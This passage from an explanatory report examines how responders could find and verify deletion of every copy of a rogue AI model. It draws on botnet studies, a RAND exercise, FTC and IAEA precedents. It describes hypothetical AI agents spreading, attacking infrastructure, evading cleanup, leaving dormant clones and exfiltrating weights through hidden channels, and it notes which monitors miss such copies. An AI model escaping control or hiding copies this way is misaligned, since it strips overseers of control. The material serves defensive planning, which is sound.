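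Mozi survived even though half of its infections lasted less than about 10.5 hours, because it infected new devices roughly as fast as it lost old ones. It spread without any maintenance from its creators, using flaws that dated from 2022 or earlier. In September 2025, infections in Pakistan rose sharply, and the number of infected sources at one internet provider went from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that someone had connected a batch of old, vulnerable devices. Removing almost every copy would therefore not have been enough as long as one remaining device could infect others and new targets kept arriving.

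They also found that 83 of the roughly 350,000 members they observed stayed online throughout the measurements, and that 71% of the others listed at least one of those 83 as a contact. Removing such long-lived members might break up the network much faster than cleaning devices at random. Responders to a rogue AI could look for similar machines, such as a server that many copies used to exchange messages, though the AI would probably look for replacements.

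### Why a large model is not a worm

A worm is small and runs on almost any device with a flaw it can exploit, whereas a large model needs scarce hardware. If each of Mozi's 12,500 devices had 100 megabytes of memory to spare, together they would have 1.25 terabytes, enough for only one copy of the one-terabyte example model.

That copy would not run for long. It would need 10,000 of the devices at once, and infections in the study lasted about 49 hours on average, a figure raised by a few that went on for months. At that rate, one of the 10,000 would drop out about every 18 seconds. Each token would also have to pass through thousands of slow household connections. These limits make a botnet that can knock websites offline nearly useless for running a model of that size.

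The scarcity of suitable hardware helps the responders. Cleaning up Conficker meant reaching millions of owners, many of whom did not know their computers were infected. Running copies of the terabyte model would mostly be in data centres. Where the operators cooperate, responders could end a worldwide spread through many local shutdowns, each of the kind Vermeer called trivially easy.

The advantage is smaller for smaller models. A 30-billion-parameter derivative could run on a good gaming computer, and there are far more of those than large data centres. The advantage also applies only to running copies. Conficker and Mozi infections could be counted because the infected machines kept communicating, whereas a weight file on an unplugged drive sends no traffic.

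An AI could also react to the clean-up. Human programmers wrote Conficker's later versions, and Mozi has used the same old flaws for years. A model that could find new flaws itself might reinfect a cleaned machine another way, or notice that responders were about to reach a data centre and move elsewhere first. An AI is easier to find than a worm because it needs scarce hardware, but its ability to adapt could make it harder to remove. Which matters more probably depends on how small a dangerous model can be.

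### An exercise with officials in the room

Organising hundreds of local shutdowns in different countries would be a job for governments. RAND tested how American decision-makers might approach it in an exercise run four times from the spring of 2025, with different participants each time. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer, reported the results in *Infinite Potential* in October 2025.

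Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former US government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts. They played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president on security, and had two hours to recommend a response. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack of unknown origin hit vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

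The players first had to work out who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese military action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could not easily mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first week could ruin the response a week later. The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of important infrastructure.

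In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down the systems most at risk and leave the others running. They thought the government had little ability to do this because it did not know which systems were vulnerable, private companies owned most of the equipment, and many of the robots might come from foreign manufacturers. Some players wanted physical shutdown switches, since an AI that controlled a machine's software might disable a software switch. Others worried that putting a physical switch in every connected product could harm security and civil rights.

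When they learned that the attacker was an AI, every group wanted to strike back but was unsure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer's study later found unpromising. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the story. In two of the runs, the players also disagreed about what the public should do. Some wanted civilians to destroy potentially dangerous machines, while others feared this would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

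The exercise is better evidence about the government's preparation than about the AI. RAND wrote the scenario, including how far the agents had spread, so the players' pessimism partly reflects what they were given. They also had only two hours. But their uncertainty about who could order which shutdown did not depend on how capable the fictional agents were.

The players wanted a detailed response plan before any crisis, including a private channel to the Chinese government for discussing rogue AI. Vermeer, whose study looked only at what the United States could do alone and quickly, similarly argues that governments that had planned together could instead rely on fast local and national responses. They would still need a way to talk to one another during the emergency. One group of players noted that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telephone and internet equipment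 by then, so officials would need a separate, trusted communication system already in place.

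## Verifying that no copy remains

Suppose responders have erased every known copy of a rogue AI, and officials have to decide whether to reconnect the networks they shut down. Their decision depends on whether any unknown copies remain. A company that has deleted a dangerous model from its own data centre faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

### A correct list and a complete list

Suppose the company gives an inspector a list of 40 drives that held the weights and claims to have erased them all. The inspector can examine each drive and perhaps fill it with random data to show that it holds nothing else. If all 40 pass, the list is correct, but it is complete only if no other drive held a copy. Nuclear inspectors make the same distinction between correctness and completeness, a theme of an interview series from PNNL, an American national laboratory.

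The inspector can check that the list is correct by examining the 40 drives on it, but to check that it is complete, they have to consider every other drive, including drives the company has never owned.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of AI treaties in a similar way. States would have to check that each other's declared uses of computing follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Ruling out undeclared uses means accounting for all the work done in known data centres and making sure that nobody has a hidden one. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. The terabyte example model can run on 13 accelerators, and a stored copy uses none, so a surviving copy would be much harder to find than such a project.

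### Why nobody can prove that a file has no copy

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Suppose two companies each erase a weight file in front of an inspector, and neither has another copy except one that the second company hid on a portable drive the night before. The inspector sees the same thing at both companies, so no test of what they show can reveal which one kept a copy. Only outside evidence could, such as camera footage from that night or an employee's testimony.

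The same problem arises whenever a developer gives its weights to someone else. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which is about privacy tests for trained models, treats any release of weights as irreversible, even to a single known partner. A partner that deletes the weights as promised can't prove that it did.

Quantum physics allows an exception, because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, Broadbent and Islam (2019) designed a form of encryption that lets the holder of an encrypted message prove that they have given up any chance of reading it. They compare the holder to someone who returns a locked safe and so can't read the papers inside, even if they later get the key. The holder of an ordinary encrypted file could return it and keep a copy.

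In simplified form, their method works like this:

1. The sender prepares a long row of qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Each holds a random 0 or 1 in one of two encodings, which the sender also picks at random. Reading a qubit in the right encoding gives its bit, but reading it in the wrong one gives a random result and destroys the bit.
2. The sender uses the bits in the first encoding to scramble the message. The bits in the second encoding serve only as a check.
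3. To delete the message, the holder reads every qubit in the second encoding and sends the results to the sender. This destroys the bits that could have unscrambled the message.
4. The sender compares the results with the check bits and accepts the deletion if they match.

A holder who wants to cheat doesn't know which qubits are check bits. Each qubit the holder secretly reads in the first encoding has about a 1 in 2 chance of being a check bit, and if it is, the holder has a 1 in 2 chance of reporting the wrong value. The chance of going undetected is therefore about 3/4 for one qubit and 0.75^20, or 0.3%, for 20. The full method tolerates a few errors because real quantum devices are noisy, but it also processes the bits so that a few secretly read ones are useless.

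Quantum encryption can't prove that someone running a model has deleted every copy of its weights. The proof works only if the holder doesn't get the key until after the deletion. Broadbent and Islam explain that a holder with both the key and the qubits could read the message and still produce a convincing proof. Anyone running a model already has its decrypted weights and could save them to another disk. Today's models have also been ordinary files since their training, so people may have copied them before any quantum encryption.

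The method might suit a company that stores an encrypted backup for a developer and never runs it. The company would need hardware that could preserve qubits for as long as it kept the backup. In the original design, the key for checking the proof also has to stay secret, according to *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021). A court or inspector without that key would have to take the developer's word that the proof was valid.

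### What each kind of evidence misses

Since no test can prove that a weight file has no copy, an inspector has to rely on indirect evidence.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories and access logs | Copies that people made through systems with logging | Copies from before the logging began, or by someone who can edit the log |
| Records of outgoing data | A large transfer over a monitored connection | Slow or disguised transfers, and portable drives |
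| Searches for unregistered inference | Copies running on machines the searcher can reach | Stored copies, and copies on other people's machines |
| Monitoring of accelerators and power | Large undeclared computing jobs | Small jobs and stored copies |
| Inspections | What is at a site on the day of the visit | Unknown sites, and drives that someone moved beforehand |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secrets that several people share | A secret that one person keeps |

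Access logs are most useful if they go back to the day the weights were created and if the people who could copy the weights could not edit the logs. Companies often also record hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, its hash no longer matches the recorded one. But *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which uses hashes to record the removal of training data from a model, warns that they don't protect against a dishonest operator who controls both the file and the recorded hash. It suggests authenticated logs or confirmation from an outside party. A hash also doesn't show how many copies of a file exist. Investigators can use it to search a disk for exact copies, but they would miss a fine-tuned version because changing even one weight changes the hash.

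Investigators who check records of outgoing data have to distinguish a theft from normal traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that companies serving AI models often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day. A thief who disguised a terabyte of model weights as 1% of a daily flow of 500 gigabytes would need 200 days to send it all, and no single day's total would look unusual.

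A compromised server could also hide weights in the model's answers by choosing among words that would all read naturally. To detect this, an inspector can rerun a sample of requests with the same random numbers and check that the words match. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) found that such checks can limit the leak but not stop it, since any server has to send out answers. Some attacks that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses.

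At 0.03 bits per token, a service that produced 100 billion tokens a day would need over seven years to leak the terabyte file. A 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, perhaps a few long answers. This check is therefore good evidence that nobody smuggled out the weights in answers, but it does little to rule out a leak of the key to an encrypted copy.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world. This would remove the need to trust the operator's own account of its traffic, but the paper excludes undeclared computing from its scope.

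Searches for unregistered inference, such as the one OpenAI runs on its own systems, work only within one company. Monitoring accelerators and power can extend beyond one company, but it works best for large projects. Baker and colleagues describe comparing a data centre's declared work with its total computing, which an inspector could estimate from its power use. If a server with eight accelerators draws 10 kilowatts, the two servers that run the terabyte example would draw 20 kilowatts, or 0.02% of the power of a 100-megawatt data centre. An ordinary change in workload or cooling could easily hide that.

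The copy might also be in a building that nobody is monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI matched only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific facilities. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Even 100,000 of these, if they had 80 gigabytes of memory each, could run over 7,600 instances of the terabyte model in the earlier example.

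Data centres stand out from other buildings mainly because of their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 labelled data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which inspectors could plausibly examine one by one. The two servers in the example need 1/500 as much power as the smallest of these and would fit in a basement. According to the paper, as inspectors look for smaller facilities, the facilities look more like ordinary buildings and the number of buildings to check grows, until the search becomes intractable.

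A data centre on the seabed would be a more unusual hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or cameras could reveal one, a question nobody had seriously investigated before. An owner would hardly need an underwater data centre to hide a single copy of a model.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technical methods that aren't yet feasible. For example, inspectors can open a cabinet instead of relying on a sensor to detect what is in it, but they still need to know which buildings to visit.

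People are the best source of information about undeclared buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests interviewing researchers, hardware sellers and air conditioning installers, and running sting operations against people who trade in unmonitored chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance and groups the methods for finding covert projects separately.

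Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a hidden copy when more people know about it. If 50 people know about a hidden data centre and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If only one engineer knows about a copy, kept on a drive at home, the chance is 5%. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

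"Verifying International Agreements on AI" is fairly optimistic about treaties, because states could combine six largely independent approaches: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested under attack. Even if all six approaches worked, they would be less independent when the target is a stored copy. The first three all monitor chips in use, so they would all miss a weight file on an unplugged drive, leaving only the methods that rely on people and intelligence.

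### What twelve quiet months show

After the searches end, people can keep watching for signs of a surviving copy, such as an intrusion in the AI's style or an unexplained computing job. The better the watchers are at detecting a copy, the more each month without a sign lowers the chance that one survives.

Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a copy survives, and that they would detect an active one with a probability of 20% each month. The chance that an active copy goes unnoticed for 12 months is 0.8^12, or about 6.9%. There are then two ways to get a year of silence. Either a copy survives and nobody notices it, with probability 0.10 × 0.069 = 0.0069, or no copy survives, with probability 0.90. The probability that a copy survives, given the silence, is:

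0.0069 ÷ (0.0069 + 0.90) ≈ 0.8%

So a year of silence reduces the probability from 10% to 0.8%, which many officials might accept as low enough to relax.

Suppose that half of the possible survivors are dormant, such as weight files on unplugged drives, and that the watchers can't detect them. The probability that a surviving copy goes unnoticed for the year is then 0.5 × 0.069 + 0.5 × 1, or about 53%. By the same calculation, the probability that a copy survives given that none was noticed is 0.053 ÷ (0.053 + 0.90), or about 5.6%.

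| Months of silence | If any survivor would be active | If half the possible survivors are dormant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| 24 | 0.05% | 5.3% |

In the last column, the probability never falls below about 5.3%, however long monitoring continues. After 12 months, about 94% of the remaining risk comes from dormant copies, so another year of the same monitoring would barely reduce it. Investigators would do better to search storage rooms, question former employees or offer a reward for missing drives.

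Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI working against its operators may leave dormant clones on many devices while responders contain it. He calls verification crucial and very challenging, but leaves it outside his framework.

The result also depends on the assumed detection rate. If the watchers have only a 5% chance each month of noticing an active copy, a year of silence lowers the probability that a copy survives to 5.7%, even assuming that any surviving copy is active. People who run a monitoring system are likely to overestimate how good it is. They could measure its detection rate by having a separate team run harmless test models on machines hidden from the watchers and counting how many the watchers find.

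The starting figure of 10% is also a judgement. If investigators had started with a 50% chance that a copy survived, the probability would be 6.4% after 12 months with no sign of one, assuming no copies were dormant. The starting figure should be higher for a model whose files were accessible to thousands of users than for one whose files never left a single guarded cluster.

### A sworn statement that the models are gone

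The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, to delete its models. In a complaint announced in January 2021, the FTC (2021) alleged that Everalbum had turned on facial recognition for most users without their consent and had kept photos it had promised to delete when users deactivated their accounts.

Earlier settlements had usually let companies keep what they had built from such data. The law firm Weil notes that Google and YouTube kept their algorithms after a children's privacy case, and quotes Commissioner Rohit Chopra calling the Everalbum order "an important course correction".

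The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. This definition is broad because it depends on where a model came from, not on its name or exact weights. It would cover a fine-tuned version of a face recognition model, and probably a distilled one too.

Everalbum had to submit a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming the deletion. It also had to file a sworn compliance report after a year and keep all records needed to show it had complied. If the FTC requested more reports or records, the company had ten days to provide them. The FTC could interview anyone at the company who agreed to talk, and its staff could pose as customers. The order did not require an inspector to examine the drives, or the company to list where its copies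 had been.

A sworn statement gives the person who signs it a strong reason to be honest. According to Weil, the FTC could not seek civil penalties for Everalbum's original conduct because it was a first offence. Violating the final order could lead to such penalties, so lying about the deletion was legally riskier than the original conduct.

The threat of punishment does much less to prevent mistakes. An executive can honestly swear that every copy is gone while one remains on a forgotten drive. Similarly, OpenAI at first missed a checkpoint that was still in use. The order also covered only Everalbum, its successors and people acting with it who knew of the order, so a customer who had obtained a model earlier and acted independently would probably have had no duty to delete it.

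### South Africa's uranium

Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, asked the agency to verify that South Africa had declared all of its nuclear material and facilities. The country had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It gave the agency its list that October. Olli Heinonen notes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that the list did not mention the weapons programme.

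The inspectors could check whether quantities of uranium added up, which they could not do with copies of a computer file. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form needed for bombs. An enrichment plant concentrates uranium-235 in one stream and leaves depleted uranium in another. Because the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the amount that went in must equal the amount that came out, plus losses.

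Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium containing 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. If its declared product contains 2.7 kilograms, the depleted uranium should contain the other 4.4. If inspectors find only 4.0, then 400 grams are unaccounted for. Somebody may have hidden them, or the measurement of the depleted uranium may be about 9% too low.

Inspectors in South Africa had this problem. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported apparent discrepancies at both of the country's enrichment plants. Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and had chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons, attributed the discrepancies to over 270 cylinders of depleted uranium, which together held far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched product. Nobody had measured the cylinders accurately because the material was worth little.

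Despite the discrepancies, the inspectors "found no evidence" that the declared inventory was incomplete, according to the 1992 report. They also "found no evidence" of nuclear testing at a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a corrugated metal building. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme, and the agency learned that the site had two shafts for nuclear tests. According to Stumpf, workers had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of them in 1987. The inspectors had probably stood in that shed. Their statement about testing was accurate, since South Africa says it never carried out a test, but a finding of "no evidence" can mean little when inspectors are looking for the wrong thing.

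Confidence grew after the disclosure. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes 22 missions that included more than 150 inspections. The inspectors examined many thousands of operating records and reduced the discrepancy at the plant that had made the weapons material. They then judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could not have produced significantly more highly enriched uranium than South Africa had declared.

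The inspectors were lucky that the records existed. Safeguards agreements required countries to keep them for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s, and there were figures for the pilot plant's electricity use from 1980 onwards. An enrichment plant uses a lot of power, so hidden production would probably have shown up in those figures. South Africa also let inspectors visit "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", as Stumpf put it. The country wanted others to believe it, which made the inspectors' work much easier than it would be with an owner who had something to hide.

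Even so, the check took years. Heinonen reports that the agency's statement for 2010 was the first to list South Africa among the countries with no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities, 19 years after South Africa's first declaration.

The agency also had to decide when a weapon component counted as destroyed. One requirement was that nobody could rebuild it faster or more cheaply than they could make a new one. By that standard, a weight file is destroyed when recovering it would take at least as long and cost at least as much as training the model again.

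The balancing method only partly works for AI. A training run of 10^26 operations needs thousands of accelerators for months, so an inspector could use records of chips and electricity to estimate how many such models a company could have trained. That might expose a secret second model, but it would not expose a second copy of the first, because copying a terabyte takes almost no electricity and uses up nothing an inspector could count.

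### Whose records the certifier relies on

Everalbum itself certified that it had carried out its deletion. The U.S. House of Representatives bill on AI shutdowns would have a government department audit a company's confirmation, and an international agency did the checking in South Africa. An outside certifier has less reason to lie than the owner, but the owner still runs the machines and keeps most of the logs. If the certifier only reads those logs, the certificate still depends on the owner's own claim.

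A certifier can rely less on the developer's own records by using records that other people keep. The cloud company has bills for storage, the network provider has traffic totals, and chip sellers know how many accelerators they delivered. A developer that wants to hide a copy would have to make its logs agree with all of these. Developers could also send their access logs to an outside party as they create them, so that nobody at the company could rewrite them later. This has to begin before anything goes wrong, because logs handed over after an incident may already be false.

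The inspectors in South Africa compared two sets of records in this way. The Atomic Energy Corporation had supplied highly enriched uranium to Armscor, the state arms company, which returned it when the weapons were dismantled. The two organisations' records agreed, and the IAEA concluded that Armscor had returned all the material. But both organisations belonged to the same government, so the match was weaker evidence than one between rivals' records would have been.

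South Africa also kept inspectors from seeing the shipping documents for some imported uranium, according to the IAEA, because it wanted to protect the identity of its foreign suppliers. An AI developer would have similar reasons to restrict an inspector, because a search of every drive would expose trade secrets and customers' data as well as hidden weights. A copy could remain on any drive exempted from the search.

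It helps if the certifier is present while the owner destroys the system, because a witness can count the items before they are destroyed, which nobody can do from the debris. President de Klerk appointed a retired academic to audit the dismantling of South Africa's nuclear weapons as it took place, while the programme was still secret. But de Klerk chose the auditor himself, and a foreign government would have had good reason to want its own.

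### Evidence that disappears with the system

The machines that ran a rogue AI may hold the best record of where its copies went. Their logs and memory can contain the addresses it contacted, the accounts it opened and the keys it used. If responders destroy a server before copying this data, they may remove one copy but lose the information needed to find others. Researchers who tracked the Mozi botnet used contact lists from infected devices, and wiping those devices first would have erased the lists.

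South Africa destroyed much of the evidence of its nuclear weapons programme. On 17 March 1993, the president ordered the destruction of the programme's documents, and it was complete on 23 March, the day before he told Parliament that the programme had existed. South African History Online reports that about 12,000 documents were destroyed and that the purpose was later said to be preventing a future government from rebuilding the weapons. That aim was sensible, but the destruction left large gaps in the historical record. When the IAEA found that some drawings and components remained, it recommended destroying the sensitive ones but keeping the archive records for another three months in case questions came up.

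The Everalbum order dealt with the same conflict by letting the company keep material that the law required as evidence. The company had to describe what it kept and why, then delete it within 30 days after the obligation ended and submit another sworn statement.

Deleting an AI's weights also destroys evidence that could identify a surviving copy. Suppose investigators find a suspicious model on a stranger's computer two years after a company erased the last known copy. A saved hash of the original would let them recognise an exact copy, but to recognise a fine-tuned version they would need to compare its weights with the original's, which the company has destroyed.

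They could keep a small sample instead. A million weights, picked at random from the example's trillion, would take up about a megabyte, plus a few more megabytes to record their positions. Nobody could run the model from a millionth of its weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the sample should still closely match a fine-tuned copy. A careful thief might defeat the comparison by rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, and a model distilled from the original would not match at all.
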